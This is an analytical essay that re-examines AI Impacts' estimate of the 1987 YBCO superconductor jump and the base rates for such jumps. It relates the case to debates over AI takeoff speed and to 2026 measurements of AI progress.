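AI Impacts took its data from a chart on the Cambridge teaching site and checked most of the points against other sources. The next table applies AI Impacts' formula to other dates, temperatures and records, so its figures are not AI Impacts' own.

| Change to the data | YBCO's jump, straight line | YBCO's jump, exponential |
|---|---|---|
| None (AI Impacts' data) | 140 years | 33 years |
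| Dates corrected to April 1911, January 1986 and January 1987 | 140 years | 33 years |
| LBCO at 30 K instead of 35 K | 182 years | 42 years |
| Zero resistance required of the copper oxides | 173 years | 31 years |
| LBCO and YBCO as one step from 23.2 K | 215 years | 37 years |
| A 40 K record before YBCO | 112 years | 28 years |
| A 46 K record before YBCO | 85 years | 22 years |
| A 52 K record, under pressure, before YBCO | 65 years | 17 years |

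Correcting the dates makes no difference, because a few months hardly change a 75-year average. LBCO's temperature matters more. The 35 K figure is an onset temperature, whereas *High-temperature superconductors: underlying physics and applications* (Bussmann-Holder and Keller, 2019) puts the sharp drop in Bednorz and Müller's published curve at about 30 K. With 30 K, LBCO's jump falls to just under ten years and no longer counts as a discontinuity. YBCO's jump grows to 182 years, because it starts from a lower record and a slower trend.

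By the zero-resistance test, LBCO only equalled the old record, so YBCO accounts for the whole rise to about 80 K. The 173-year figure is approximate because a strict record for niobium-germanium would have been somewhat lower than 23.2 K.

Treating the two copper oxides as one step gives the largest figure, 215 years. Grace described the event in much the same way in 2015, though she put the jump at 150 years. AI Impacts would also have measured 215 years if a laboratory had happened to make YBCO first. Grace wonders why the least surprising copper oxide came first, and guesses that there are many unsurprising ones and that people remember only those found before the exciting ones. If so, the order of discovery is partly luck, and so is the split into jumps of 26 and 140 years.

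AI Impacts' data also leave out a record. In 2020, Grace noticed a chart with another material between LBCO and YBCO, but thought it unlikely to change the conclusion of a large jump from around 30 K to around 90 K. The missing material is probably the strontium version of LBCO, which appears in a record chart from the German physics site Welt der Physik (2015). It belongs in the series because several groups had confirmed it at about 40 K by the end of 1986. Including it makes YBCO's jump 112 years. Chu and colleagues give only "high 30s K" for the strontium compound, and using 38 K makes the jump 124 years.

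Grace is therefore right that YBCO's jump still exceeds 100 years of progress on a straight-line trend, but by a much smaller margin than the 140-year figure suggests. Any accepted record above about 42.5 K before YBCO would bring the jump below 100 years. The 46 K onset claimed in Beijing would be high enough, though the evidence for it is weaker. If AI Impacts applied its 35% exponential weight to the series with the 40 K record, the ordinary average would be 83 years.

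*Recent Studies in Superconductivity at Extreme Pressures* (2007) reports a second 40 K result from the same weeks, separate from the strontium result: Chu's group raised LBCO's transition temperature from 32 K to 40 K by applying 1.4 gigapascals of pressure. The 52 K result also needed pressure. *High Pressure Effects on Superconductivity* calls 52.5 K a new record in early 1987, and AI Impacts defines its measure as the highest temperature at which any material is known to superconduct, with no condition on pressure. Read literally, that definition includes the 52.5 K result and reduces YBCO's jump to about 65 years.

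It makes sense to leave out a material that superconducts only under high pressure, because it is of little use in a wire or a magnet and most records before 1986 were for materials at ordinary pressure. The 112-year figure is the best estimate for a straight-line trend, because it counts a confirmed record and compares it with similar ones. For an exponential trend, no choice in the table gives more than 42 years. All of the results are above ten years, so YBCO is a discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition whichever curve and data one picks.

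### From 0.41 to 5.7 K a year

AI Impacts also reports that progress sped up with YBCO, from 0.41 to 5.7 K a year. The first rate is the average from mercury to LBCO. The second seems to be the average from LBCO to hydrogen sulphide in 2015, the last point on AI Impacts' chart, since (203 − 35) K over about 29.6 years is 5.7 K a year.

Hydrogen sulphide needed high pressure and is not a copper oxide, so its record is poor evidence that progress sped up from YBCO onward. The line also starts at LBCO, so it includes YBCO's own gain of 58 K, about a third of the total. AI Impacts therefore counts the same step both as a jump and as part of the faster progress that followed.

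The pace looks very different depending on the period and on whether pressure is allowed:

| Period | Pressure | Rise in the record | Average pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1911–1986 | Ordinary | 4.15 to 35 K | 0.41 K a year |
| 1986–1993 | Ordinary | 35 to 133 K | about 14 K a year |
| 1993–2026 | Ordinary | 133 to 151 K | about 0.5 K a year |
| 1986–2026 | Ordinary | 35 to 151 K | 2.9 K a year |
| 1986–2015 | Any | 35 to 203 K | 5.7 K a year |
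| 1986–2025 | Any | 35 to 298 K | 6.6 K a year |

If records set under pressure count, the hydrides have kept up the faster pace since AI Impacts published its figure. But then the 52 K result must also count, which means YBCO is no longer a large discontinuity. AI Impacts used different series for its two headline numbers, excluding a record set under pressure from the 140 years but relying on one for the 5.7 K a year.

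At ordinary pressure, the record rose about 34 times as fast between 1986 and 1993 as it had before. Even excluding the jump to YBCO, it rose 40 K from 1987 to 1993, or nearly 7 K a year. It then did not change until Deng and colleagues reached 151 K in 2026. Averaged over those 33 years, their 18 K gain gives a rate only slightly above that of 1911 to 1986.

In 2020 Grace called the case "a striking instance" of a technology bringing a new rate of progress more so than a jump. That describes the first seven years well. A forecaster in 1993 who assumed the new rate would last, and extended the line from LBCO at 14 K a year, would have expected a superconductor that worked at room temperature and ordinary pressure by about 2005.

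## How the case has been used in arguments about AI progress, 2015 to 2026

### From one of two big jumps to a footnote

In January 2015, AI Impacts knew of only two jumps equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate. The larger was nuclear weapons, at about 6,000 years, and the other was superconductors. Grace listed reasons why some people expected AI to jump as well: a single insight can transform software, nobody has to build a factory to use a new algorithm, and AI that can program might speed up its own development. If AI progress is gradual, forecasters can extrapolate from how fast machines replace workers or improve in performance, but these indicators are much less informative if progress comes in jumps.

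By 2017 Grace had looked at more technologies. Most showed either no jump or a jump of only 10 to 30 years of progress. She told Davey that big jumps are fairly rare and "should not be the default expectation".

The argument became more formal in 2018 with AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. AI Impacts started with the base rate of sudden jumps across all technologies, which it called "extremely low", having verified only about five jumps worth more than ten years of progress. It then considered eleven reasons why AGI might be an exception and found none of them convincing, though it called the question open.

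Superconductors appear only in a footnote to one of the eleven arguments, that AGI will score high on important measures from the start. AI Impacts replied that technologies that matter a lot when mature do not seem to begin with larger jumps. Among the jumps it had documented, nuclear weapons were arguably "very important", but high-temperature superconductors, rocket cars and somewhat faster aeroplanes were not. This is fair for superconductors, given how long usable wire took to develop. But four examples are too few to show that importance and jump size are unrelated, and nuclear weapons, the most important of the four, also made by far the largest jump.

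The superconductor case also bears on the argument that intelligence might have a simple recipe that someone could find in a single step. AI Impacts answered that people have invented many simple things, yet jumps are rare. YBCO has a simple recipe and did produce a jump, though nobody has counted how many simple recipes produced no jump.

Another reason to expect sudden progress is that a small technical gain might cross a threshold at which usefulness jumps. AI Impacts replied that if a gun that fired slightly faster were worth a hundred times as much, manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to make it, so value for money would not jump even if speed did. Superconductors had such a threshold at 77 K, where liquid nitrogen can replace liquid helium as the coolant. But it had not attracted the effort that the argument assumes, since Matthias counted only three productive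 laboratories in 1971. Even so, value did not jump in 1987, because YBCO, which superconducts above 77 K, made poor wire.

### The 2020 base rates and why they are too high

In 2020 Grace reported that jumps were more common than she had thought. Besides the ten large, robust jumps, AI Impacts had found five robust jumps of 10 to 100 years and 48 less certain ones. Large, robust jumps happened at an average rate of about 0.1% per trend per year and accounted for about 14% of all progress.

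These two averages apply to different questions. About 1% is a starting estimate of the chance that a given measure of AI will leap a century ahead within the next ten years. About 14% is a starting estimate of the chance that a particular gain, such as the last stretch up to human level, will come in such a leap. The second figure is higher because leaps are rare but each one brings a large amount of progress.

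The yearly rate also depends on how far back a trend goes. Superconductors had one large, robust jump in the 104 years to 2015, or about 1% a year, which is ten times the average. Some of AI Impacts' other trends cover thousands of mostly uneventful years. Superconductors are less unusual when jumps are measured as a share of total progress. YBCO's 58 K jump was 29% of the rise from mercury to hydrogen sulphide, compared with an average of 38% for trends with at least one large, robust jump. YBCO is also the only one of the ten events to happen after 1957.

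Both averages are probably too high for an ordinary technology, because AI Impacts mostly studied trends that someone already suspected of containing a jump. It offered a bounty for suggestions. If 20 out of 1,000 trends contained a large jump, and people nominated 12 of those along with 26 trends without one, the sample of 38 would show large jumps in 32% of trends, when the true share is 2%. AI Impacts did find large, robust jumps in 32% of the trends it studied, and Grace says this could at best inform an upper bound. That bound would not be strict, because poor records can hide jumps.

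AI Impacts chose superconductors for a list of cases that appeared abrupt, so the case provides little evidence about how often jumps happen. Removing it would also lower the share of trends with a large, robust jump only slightly, from 32% to about 30%.

### Grace's reading of the superconductor jump

Grace found it interesting that superconductors and nuclear weapons both involved a major change in basic science. She was unsure whether such changes make jumps more likely, or whether there are enough of them that a few would appear on her list anyway. She estimated that the twentieth century had about 70 changes of similar importance. Penicillin was one, and AI Impacts found no jump caused by it. The eight trends related to basic physics were not especially prone to jumps either.

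The details of the case weaken the link further. The main scientific surprise was LBCO, an oxide that superconducted at a higher temperature than any known metal, but its jump equaled only 26 years of progress at the previous rate. The big jump came a year later with YBCO, when Chu already expected to pass 77 K. The case also differs from nuclear weapons in that physicists understood fission before they built a bomb, but had no agreed explanation for superconductivity in the copper oxides when the record rose.

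Grace also found signs that the change of pace in superconductors is part of a wider pattern. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She suggested that anyone who sees a jump should expect more fast progress, though she called this a quick observation that needed checking. For superconductors at ordinary pressure, that expectation held only until 1993. To use her suggestion, a forecaster would also need to know how long fast periods last.

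Grace classed superconducting temperature as a technical measure. Measures of products, such as the height of buildings, had about four times as many jumps per trend as technical measures. The difference was larger for the 16 "product features", such as ship size, which averaged 4.6 jumps each, against 0.7 for the other 22 trends. Superconductors are among those 22, yet AI Impacts recorded four jumps for them. Two of these, LBCO and the bismuth compound, depend on details of the data, but even without them the average of 0.7 would have been a poor guide to this trend.

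The collection included two AI trends, chess and image recognition, and neither had a substantial jump.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on takeoff

Takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. In 2021, Paul Christiano, who co-founded AI Impacts, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated how smooth takeoff will be. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises the dispute.

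Christiano expects world output to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. It currently doubles about every 25 years. He reasons that if someone can build a powerful system this year, someone could probably have built a slightly worse one last year, and that it would already have been valuable. He accepts that features nobody is trying to improve can change very quickly, but he expects AI's usefulness to rise smoothly because AI companies will be trying hard to increase it. He still puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

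Yudkowsky replies that a smooth curve is easy to find afterwards, once you know what to plot. People living through the change may see little happen for years and then everything change at once. He also thinks the underlying progress can jump. The Wright brothers did not enlarge an aeroplane that already half worked, and the first nuclear bomb was not a bigger conventional bomb.

Yudkowsky's main example is human evolution. The steps from monkeys to chimpanzees and from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second led to science and technology. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for those abilities, so a small change could produce large gains, whereas companies would not leave such easy gains unexploited. Yudkowsky grants that people are trying to make AI general, but doubts that this guarantees a long series of weaker but useful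 versions first. He also expects AI to speed up sharply once it can improve itself. Christiano replies that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it.

Superconductors have entered the debate over whether AI progress will be sudden mainly as one entry in AI Impacts' collection of cases. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* lists each man's favourite examples, and superconductors are not among them. It mentions Grace's work only as a collection, in support of the view that technologies usually improve smoothly. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* also cites the collection as a whole, but to show that jumps usually happen where physical facts imply them.

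Christiano and Yudkowsky could each cite the case in support of their view. Christiano could say that few people were trying to raise Tc before 1986, that LBCO was a weaker forerunner of YBCO, and that the jump had no sudden effect on the economy. Yudkowsky could say that LBCO came only a year before YBCO and had well under half its Tc, and that no one could have predicted either material from the trend in metals.

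*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* traces sudden progress either to little effort going into a technology or to the technology not working at all until every part is in place. Low effort fits superconductors better, and it would make them a poor guide to AI, which now attracts enormous effort. But the jump also depended on a rare kind of material. Thousands of physicists joined the search after 1987, and by 2010 they had found no other family of materials that superconducts above 100 K at ordinary pressure.

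A remark by Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares fits the case more closely. In *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, a response to AI Impacts' 2018 arguments, Soares says the key question is whether early AGI improves because existing systems move up their curves or because new systems arrive on steeper ones. The copper oxides were systems of the second kind. The first beat the old record by only 12 K, but the family reached 133 K within seven years. Grace replied that she, too, usually uses "discontinuity" to mean one system doing much better than the one before it.

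### Sempere's 50 technologies and Shah's reply

In 2020 the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid AI Impacts' selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. After reading briefly about each, he judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have one and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies. He guessed that a closer look would confirm a third of those 12 as large and robust, and so estimated that roughly 10% of technologies have such a discontinuity. For a technology that does have one, he put the chance of it happening at about 1% a year. He raised the 10% to about 30% for AI, but said he had not done this in a principled way.

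The Wikipedia editors probably did not choose technologies for sudden progress, so this sample is less biased than AI Impacts'. However, Sempere's judgements are much rougher because he did not require numerical data. His list does not include superconductors.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that 24% was reasonable for a big jump at some point in a technology's history. He put the chance of a jump around the arrival of AGI well below 5%, leaving aside the possibility that his whole way of thinking was wrong. Shah said he would move away from the base rate if AI involved something like the "entirely new physics" behind nuclear weapons, but he saw no good reason to think general intelligence differs so much from what neural networks already do. Yudkowsky's side objected that once you know you are building something like a human mind, you should reason from what minds can do, and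 that the history of steam engines and telescopes then hardly matters.

Superconductors are a useful test of Shah's condition, because the copper oxides probably rely on a different mechanism from the older metals. But nobody could have known in 1985 whether the condition would be met. Bednorz and Müller were looking for an unusually strong version of the old mechanism, and the evidence for a new one came after their discovery. A forecaster using Shah's rule in 1985 would therefore have stayed with the low base rate.

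### Temperature compared with AI capability

Critical temperature is a single property of one compound, whereas an AI system's performance depends on chips, data, training methods and much else. An advance in one of these may therefore have only a small effect on overall performance. Grace asked in 2020 whether trends become smoother as they depend on more parts. She found the idea intuitive, but noted that the physics trends, which should have few parts, were not especially jumpy.

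AI capability is also harder to measure than temperature. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that one degree is always the same amount of warmth, whereas no AI scale has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. A benchmark can therefore make a small advance look large, or a large one look small. But even with an agreed unit like the kelvin, the size of a jump depends on the trend assumed for earlier progress. YBCO's jump equals 140 years of progress on a linear trend and 33 years on an exponential one.

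Physicists had estimated a 30 K ceiling for superconductivity from known families of metals, but high-temperature superconductors exceeded it. Predictions that AI will soon hit a limit might fail in the same way if they are based on current methods and a new method appears. However, the superconductor case is no reason to think that such a method will appear, or that it would bring a large jump.

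### AI results of 2026 in years of earlier progress

AI Impacts' unit can also describe recent AI results, as long as one separates a single step from a faster rate.

The clearest single step is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can exploit known software flaws. On this combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. That is far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but the trend was little more than a year old, so the lead was about half as long as the trend. YBCO's lead was nearly twice as long as its 75-year trend if the trend is fitted as a straight line, and a little under half as long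 if it is fitted as an exponential curve.

Part of the jump came from scale. *Claude Mythos #3* argues that Mythos does not break the trend after accounting for the time that had passed and Anthropic's renewed ability to build larger models, though that ability was itself effectively a break.

Other measurements show a faster rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the AI evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's earlier estimate, in *METR Time Horizons*, was a doubling every seven months. Time horizons now double about 3.3 times a year, which would have taken 23 months at the old rate. AI therefore gains about 11 months on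 the old trend each year, even if no single model is far ahead of the last.

The new rate is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the estimates of how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3. The horizons also don't measure practical value, which can lag well behind a record, as it did with YBCO. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from benchmarks, at 80% success, with the length of real tasks that AI completes inside companies. The projections are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

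METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers.

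METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up at Anthropic to AI itself. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The superconductor case cannot help assess this possibility, because a higher Tc did not help physicists find the next material in the way that better AI can help build its successor. In 2018 AI Impacts doubted that this feedback would be exceptional, since most feedback loops never come to dominate the world, but said that quantitative models pointing to very fast growth could change its view. METR's estimate is an early piece of the evidence such a model would need.

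The largest change is in mathematics. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025. That is more than 33 years ahead of the average earlier rate, and seven and a half years ahead of the rate in the best earlier year, when four problems were solved. The total comes from many separate results, so it is a faster rate rather than a single step. This rate cannot last long on this list, because it would use up the other 68 problems in about a year.

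The surge may count less against Christiano than it seems to. People had worked hard on famous problems for decades, but AI's mathematical ability had been improving for years before it showed up in this count. Models that had recently struggled to multiply numbers reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and they solved no famous problems at either stage. Grace described the same pattern in aviation. Planes improved steadily from 1903 but could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic non-stop until they had the range, by which time they were about four times as fast as ships. The copper oxides had no such build-up. Before 1986 the best oxide superconductor reached only 13.7 K, and nobody knew of a copper oxide that superconducted at all.
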